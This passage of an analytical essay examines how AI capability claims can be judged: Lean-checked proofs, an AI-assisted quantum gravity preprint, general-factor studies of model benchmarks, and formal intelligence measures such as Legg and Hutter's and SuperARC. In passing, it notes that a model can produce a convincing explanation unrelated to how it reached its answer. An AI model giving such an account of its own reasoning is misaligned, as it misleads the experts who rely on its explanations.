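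Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that using one computer program to check another's work need not be circular, because Lean's checker follows fixed logical rules, unlike a language model, and programmers have written separate versions of it, which are unlikely to share the same bug. The Clay Institute is more cautious. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), it still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

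People can also disagree about whether a valid theorem answers the question. In October, OpenAI said its model had proved part of another Millennium problem by showing that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists confirmed in November that the Lean theorem matched the problem. The committee did not "claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the model proved a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem specifically excludes. Lean can't settle that dispute, because it only checks that the theorem follows from the axioms.

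### The quantum gravity test

Physicists have no accepted theory that combines general relativity with quantum mechanics, which describes matter at very small scales. In September 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the physicist David Deutsch agreed to make finding one a test of AI. Unlike the Einstein test, this test has no known answer, so nothing can leak to the model, but examiners also have nothing to grade its answer against.

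At an event in Berlin, Deutsch said that language models reproduce knowledge, whereas real intelligence creates it by noticing a problem, then proposing, testing and improving a solution. 24 Канал's *Новий тест Тюрінга* reports that he was confident Einstein had done this, because we can trace which problems Einstein was working on and why. Altman asked whether a future model would count as intelligent in this sense if it solved quantum gravity and could explain its reasons. Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

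Requiring an explanation makes sense, since it could help experts understand an answer they couldn't have found. But a model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it got the answer. In the Navier–Stokes case, even a written proof and its checked version contained different arguments.

A possible first attempt appeared on 25 November 2026, when Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford-affiliated physicist who also works at OpenAI, posted a preprint he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. The work took months and about 400 million tokens, according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026).

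Physicists often treat quantum gravity as small ripples on a fixed spacetime, but their calculations produce infinities they can't remove. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, starts from a region enclosed by two cones of light, one spreading out from an earlier event and the other converging on a later one. He first solves the classical equations that constrain gravity on this boundary, then applies quantum rules to the quantities that remain free. He gets a finite answer for a process in which a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, appears and disappears, where the usual approach gives an infinite one. He also derives the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole, a known correction to it, and Einstein's equations as an approximation at low energies.

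Contradicting these established results would count heavily against the theory, but matching them is weaker evidence than it looks. Shortly before the preprint appeared, a physicist writing in Science 2.0 pointed to leakage and to the possibility that developers had tried many theories before publishing the one that fitted. Chandrasekaran compares his correction with one that another physicist had already published, so he knew what number he should get.

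Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports that Altman congratulated him and that the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri said the paper contained work that would once have taken years. But Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London said the paper came nowhere near a quantum theory of gravity and solved none of the serious problems. He had also asked Claude to review it, and Claude listed more than ten faults. Woit called the paper worthless and a publicity stunt, and said he had seen thousands of papers with similar claims, none of which had held up.

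These critics aren't neutral. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* points out that Oppenheim defends a rival theory. Woit's scepticism is reasonable because so many such papers have failed, but a reader who relied only on that record would also reject the first correct paper.

Specific objections are more useful because other physicists can check them. One critic cited in *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) says the paper assumes that its physics doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, as general relativity requires, but doesn't prove that a consistent theory meets all its assumptions. Xataka adds that the theory describes only empty space, that a footnote describes one important step as heuristic, and that the theory predicts nothing anyone can currently measure. There is also no Lean proof.

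The preprint therefore doesn't pass Deutsch and Altman's test. Even if the theory is right, Chandrasekaran may deserve much of the credit for its ideas. He said in October, when describing his use of AI on a different problem, that the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter.

A complete proof in Lean would show that a theory's mathematics was sound, but not that the theory described our universe. General relativity gained acceptance partly because astronomers confirmed its prediction about starlight during an eclipse in 1919. If the right theory of quantum gravity makes no prediction that current instruments can test, physicists would have no way to tell whether an AI had found it.

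### Abilities that would pass unnoticed

We can recognise superhuman ability in games with clear winners, in proofs of statements that people understand, and in forecasts whose outcomes we learn soon enough. We would probably recognise that an AI diagnoses disease better than doctors only if somebody followed the patients whose AI diagnoses the doctors disputed.

Superhuman judgement about what to do is much easier to miss. If an AI had an exceptional sense of which scientific questions were worth years of work, its proposals might look no better than anyone else's for decades. Similarly, if the store chain's directors thought the AI's plan to turn a third of the shops into warehouses was foolish, they would reject it and trust the AI less. A weaker system that recommended what they already favoured would seem more capable.

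The directors could at least keep a dated record of the advice they reject. If a similar chain later converted its shops and prospered, they would have some evidence that the AI had been right.

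## Whether success by any route shows general intelligence

Suppose an AI runs the store chain better than any living executive, rediscovers general relativity from the physics known in 1911 and wins every new video game it tries. Suppose nobody disputes the grading either. There is a good argument that no number of such successes could establish that the system is generally intelligent, though many people would call it that.

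### The tasks nobody tested

Anyone who concludes from a test that a system has general intelligence is using the tasks somebody put in the test to judge how the system would handle tasks it has never faced. Pollsters similarly question 1,000 voters and draw conclusions about millions, which they can do because they choose the voters at random from the whole population.

No list of all possible tasks exists, so examiners can't draw tasks from it at random and use the 3N rule to show how rare a system's failures are. Instead, they choose tasks that somebody has thought of, that fit into a test and that they know how to grade. A system could be much worse at everything else, and adding more tasks of the same kind wouldn't reveal that.

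Developers also know many of the tests in advance, so a developer could build a machine that passes every intelligence test on a published list and can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compare this problem to testing whether a sequence of digits is random. Statisticians check for many known patterns, but someone who knew the checks could construct a sequence that passed all of them and still followed a rule.

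The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter answer that if a machine succeeds in a huge range of situations, it doesn't matter whether it uses a clever algorithm or a table. That is reasonable for someone who wants to use the machine, but an examiner sees only a few of the table's entries, and these don't show what the rest contains.

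### Why a few tests say so much about a person

The same argument seems to apply to people, yet short intelligence tests predict a great deal about them. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, explained this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises later evidence that one factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences in people's scores, that estimates of g from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that g predicts education, health and performance at work.

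Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Some think g is a real property of the brain, such as its speed. Others think each test draws on many small abilities, some of which other tests also draw on. Still others think abilities help each other develop. The predictions work whichever explanation is right, because researchers have checked them in many groups of people.

That experience doesn't automatically carry over to machines. Legg and Hutter point out that human intelligence tests rely on the assumption that the person isn't merely a collection of special-purpose algorithms for answering common test questions. This is a safe assumption about a person, but a machine could be such a collection, able to get a respectable IQ score but do little else. Someone who can multiply ten-digit numbers in their head is probably good at other kinds of mathematics too, but a pocket calculator that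 can do the same multiplication is not.

### Do AI scores rise and fall together?

Researchers have looked for something like g in language models by treating each model as a person who has taken several tests. They find the weighted total of the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models, then report its share of those differences. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the share is

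share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

Five unrelated tests would give 20%, and five tests with perfectly correlated scores would give 100%.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks, but needed three factors to explain the scores: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found one general factor that accounted for about 66% of the differences among 591 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews both studies. It reports an average correlation of 0.73 for Ilić and Gignac's study and notes that the three-factor study had only 29 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the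 differences among 156 models on ten tests.

These shares are higher than the usual figure for people, but they have other possible explanations. Newer phones have better cameras and batteries than older ones, so the two correlate across phones, although a good camera doesn't improve the battery. Krakauer thinks AI scores correlate partly for the same reason, because developers design each model to improve on the last. Models also learn from much the same text, and companies train them with the popular tests in mind.

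To measure the effect of release dates, Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen had results on all five main tests, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One factor accounted for 90% of the differences in their scores. After Krakauer subtracted the steady improvement over time, it still accounted for 77%, so release dates explain only a small part of the pattern. This adjustment can't remove the effects of shared training text or model size. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters tended to score higher on the general factor.

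Krakauer also reports that the general factor has weakened as models have begun to specialise. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the differences among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for those released in the following six months, and 64% for those released after that. The last group contains only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm the change. Even random scores for four models on four tests would give a share of about 60% on average.

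Krakauer also finds that once he removes the general factor from the five main tests, most pairs of tests have a negative correlation, with an average of −0.24. Removing what five scores have in common leaves remainders that roughly cancel out, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, so the finding need not mean that models give up one skill to gain another.

The strong general factor could mean that the models are general or that the tests are too similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* favours the second explanation for its own result, and proposes tests of more basic and distinct mental tasks. If ten benchmarks all consist of written questions with short answers, the correlation between them is little evidence of whether a model could run a shop. Ilić and Gignac also ask whether the scores show intelligence or only achievement,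 meaning knowledge and skills the model has already acquired. According to Krakauer, they conclude that the scores show achievement.

A correlation also describes how models compare with each other. If one model beats its rivals on four tests, it will probably beat them on a similar fifth, but all of them could still fail a sixth.

### A score for every possible environment

Legg and Hutter avoid choosing particular tests by defining intelligence over every task a computer could set. They start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

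Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent under test, which chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's average total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

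The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit in the environment's shortest program. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 30-bit program about one in a billion. Some such weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally.

Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments with Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is best. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test.

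The definition gives sensible results in some simple cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does well in just one fairly complex environment. A crude program that records which actions earned rewards would score higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

The weights make less sense for choosing a chief executive. A program describing several hundred stores, their customers and their rivals would be extremely long, so running the chain well would add almost nothing to an AI's score. An AI could fail at every job that people do and still score well on simple environments. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects their appeal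 to Occam's razor.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K(μ) for every environment. To be sure a program is the shortest, we would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify which ones.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the definition into a practical test. The original paper had suggested that an examiner could generate environments at random and replace K with a computable measure of complexity that also counts running time. But the examiner would again be testing a sample of tasks.

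### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A program for chess might take only a few bits in a language with chess as a built-in command, but thousands in another. Legg and Hutter must therefore measure K on a particular idealised computer, called the reference machine.

For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters, because a program that translates between two machines' languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description. But in this formula, a 20-bit difference in description length changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

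*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of weights, which is equivalent to the choice of reference machine. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter invented, has the highest possible score on the original measure. Changing the weights can bring AIXI's score as close as desired to the minimum. It can also bring the score of any rule that a computer could follow as close as desired to the maximum.

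Leike and Hutter do this by giving most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a chosen rule, and gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. If the rule is "never change a price", an executive who never changes a price will score as highly intelligent. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

This example is artificial, and no honest examiner would choose such a machine. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. But somebody has to decide which machines are simple. One proposal is to choose a machine that other machines can easily simulate, or that can easily simulate them. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers a version of this and objects that it only moves the choice to the machine used for comparison.

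### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, thinks intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Skill alone isn't enough to show intelligence, because a developer can produce it by giving the system plenty of practice or built-in knowledge. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he measures this efficiency over a range of tasks, relative to the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it already knows.

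Suppose two AI systems reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but Chollet would consider the first far more intelligent, provided it hadn't already practised on similar games.

That condition is very hard to check. If the store chain's AI had studied thousands of similar companies, its success might show little intelligence in Chollet's sense. The examiner would need a complete account of its training and a way to measure how closely that training resembled the job. Outsiders can't even establish whether Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3. Comparison with humans is also difficult, because an adult playing an ARC game brings decades of experience with objects and goals.

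*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning is all we mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cautions that ARC, which uses a specific class of puzzle, might measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence.

Legg and Hutter disagree with part of Chollet's approach. Their measure rewards an agent for learning quickly during the test but doesn't penalize it for what it knew beforehand. A company hiring a chief executive would probably prefer their measure, since it wants good results however much practice they took. Chollet's measure would be more useful if the company wanted to know how the AI would handle a crisis unlike anything in its training.

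### Every average needs weights

Both definitions combine results from many tasks, so somebody has to decide how much each task counts. That decision determines whether a system that scores 90 on one task and 30 on another ranks above a system that scores 60 on both.

| Weight on first task | Weight on second task | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60 | 60 |
| 70% | 30% | 72 | 60 |
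| 30% | 70% | 48 | 60 |

A leads whenever the first task counts for more than half. The scores themselves can't tell us whether it should.

Weighting every test equally still involves a choice about how much each ability counts. If the examiner adds a third test that is nearly the same as the first, A will probably score about 90 on it and B about 60. A then leads by an average of about 70 to 60, although neither system has changed. Similarly, a collection of benchmarks with six mathematics tests and one planning test treats mathematics as a larger part of intelligence than planning, perhaps without anyone intending it.

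Someone who agrees with Demis Hassabis that a general intelligence shouldn't be "jagged" might ignore averages and compare the systems' lowest scores. B then wins by 60 to 30. Such choices stop mattering only when one system does at least as well as the other on every task and better on some. A claim that an AI beat the best human experts on every task in a test is therefore easier to defend than one based on its average score, though it still covers only those tasks.

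### Zenil's test of superintelligence

A team led by Hector Zenil of King's College London has tried to test for general intelligence and superintelligence using the same mathematics as Legg and Hutter. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) described the test as free of the human-focused assumptions behind other tests. *Nature Communications* published the test in June 2026.

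Zenil believes that understanding something means compressing it. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he describes science as the history of compression, because a short theory of planetary motion can replace a long record of the planets' positions. He objects that the original ARC puzzles ask a system to behave like a human, which "doesn't necessarily mean it's intelligent".

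Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, gave language models 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that would reproduce each one. For 0101010101, a good answer would be "repeat 01 five times". A model could also list the positions of the ones, or simply copy out the sequence. All three answers are correct, but only the first describes the pattern. The score is

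φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100,

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of answers that give a real formula, a list of positions and a copy. Each δ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well those answers compress the sequences. Wrong answers earn nothing. The team can't calculate Kolmogorov complexity either, so it estimates it by running a very large number of small programs and combining the results.

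The table shows five of the 28 language models. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives every correct answer full weight instead of dividing by 10 or 100.

| Model | Real formulas | Lists of positions | Copies | Wrong | Published score | Score with full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 | 0.33 |
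| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 | 0.09 |
| Gemini (earlier version) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 | 0.00 |

ChatGPT-4.5 came first among the language models, and many newer ones did worse. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models are far from general intelligence and can lose basic reasoning ability while they improve on tests designed around people. Zenil suspects that companies optimise their models for those tests.

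The ranking depends heavily on the weights. With full weights, the Gemini model that copied every sequence would have come first. Marking copying down makes sense because copying shows no grasp of a pattern. But if a sequence has no pattern, copying it is the best anyone can do, and that answer still scores at most 0.01.

Of the 28 language models, 15 got every answer wrong, so the test can't distinguish between those 15. ChatGPT-5.2 was very likely able to copy a short string of zeros and ones. It may have attempted real formulas and failed, in which case it scored lower because it attempted the harder task. These scores of zero are therefore weak evidence of what the newer models can do with different instructions.

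The choice of sequences mattered too. Language models did considerably better on sequences of ordinary whole numbers, but the team left these out of the main results because it thought the models had memorized them in training. That may be right, since famous sequences appear in many books. The models may also be better at finding patterns in the kind of numbers they usually work with.

Only the team's own method for finding short programs got a perfect score, 1.000, and the team says it would excel "by design". The test also uses that method to measure complexity. The method can't hold a conversation or run a shop, so a perfect score isn't enough to show general intelligence. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that a system could do extremely well on their test or on ARC while lacking common sense and social intelligence. Their results are better evidence about one skill, finding short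 descriptions of sequences, than about general intelligence.

### What it means to saturate a test

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, where it scored 99.9% with the company's own memory features. ARC Prize, which ran the test, says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI. These statements are compatible because a system can saturate a test, meaning reach its maximum score, without having every ability the test was supposed to represent.

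On Chollet's definition, the score would be strong evidence of intelligence only if Astra had little practice at similar games, and outsiders don't know how much it had. Ordinary people can learn the ARC games easily, so when the best models scored below 1%, they lacked an ability that people have. Astra's success removes that objection but leaves open whether it lacks other abilities.

OpenAI's supporters could fairly complain that a test seems to count only when the AI fails. Examiners can avoid responding to each success with another test by saying in advance which set of results would persuade them and by including tasks that nobody has yet designed.

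### How far converging results go

The strongest reply to all these objections is that we measure every trait by converging results on a limited number of tasks. Nobody has tested a person on every possible task, so if proof required that, no person could be shown to have general intelligence either.

The reply is right that results on unlike tasks can be strong evidence. Suppose a general system succeeds at 95% of all tasks, and a patchwork of special skills succeeds at 60%. An independent examiner draws ten unlike tasks at random, without either developer knowing them in advance. The general system would pass all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and the patchwork about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰), so ten passes would favour the general system by about 100 to 1.

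If the developer had prepared its system for those ten tasks, the patchwork would pass them too, and the result would favour neither explanation. The same is true if the ten tasks all depend on one skill. An AI that successfully runs the store chain, a hotel chain and a shipping line may be using many of the same abilities in all three jobs. Success at learning an unfamiliar game, repairing a machine and settling a dispute between neighbours would add more evidence of general intelligence.

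Psychologists also trust human intelligence tests because the scores predict things outside the tests. AI researchers could similarly publish a prediction of how well a model will do on a new kind of task, then have somebody else choose the task. If such predictions kept coming true, they would be much better evidence of a general ability than another high score. Researchers would have to repeat the check for each new generation of models, since the pattern might not hold.

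Even then, the evidence would cover only tasks like those the examiners could find and grade. It also couldn't show whether the system was general or a patchwork of narrow skills that happened to cover 95% of tasks. The store chain might never notice the difference unless it faced a crisis that fell in the other 5%.
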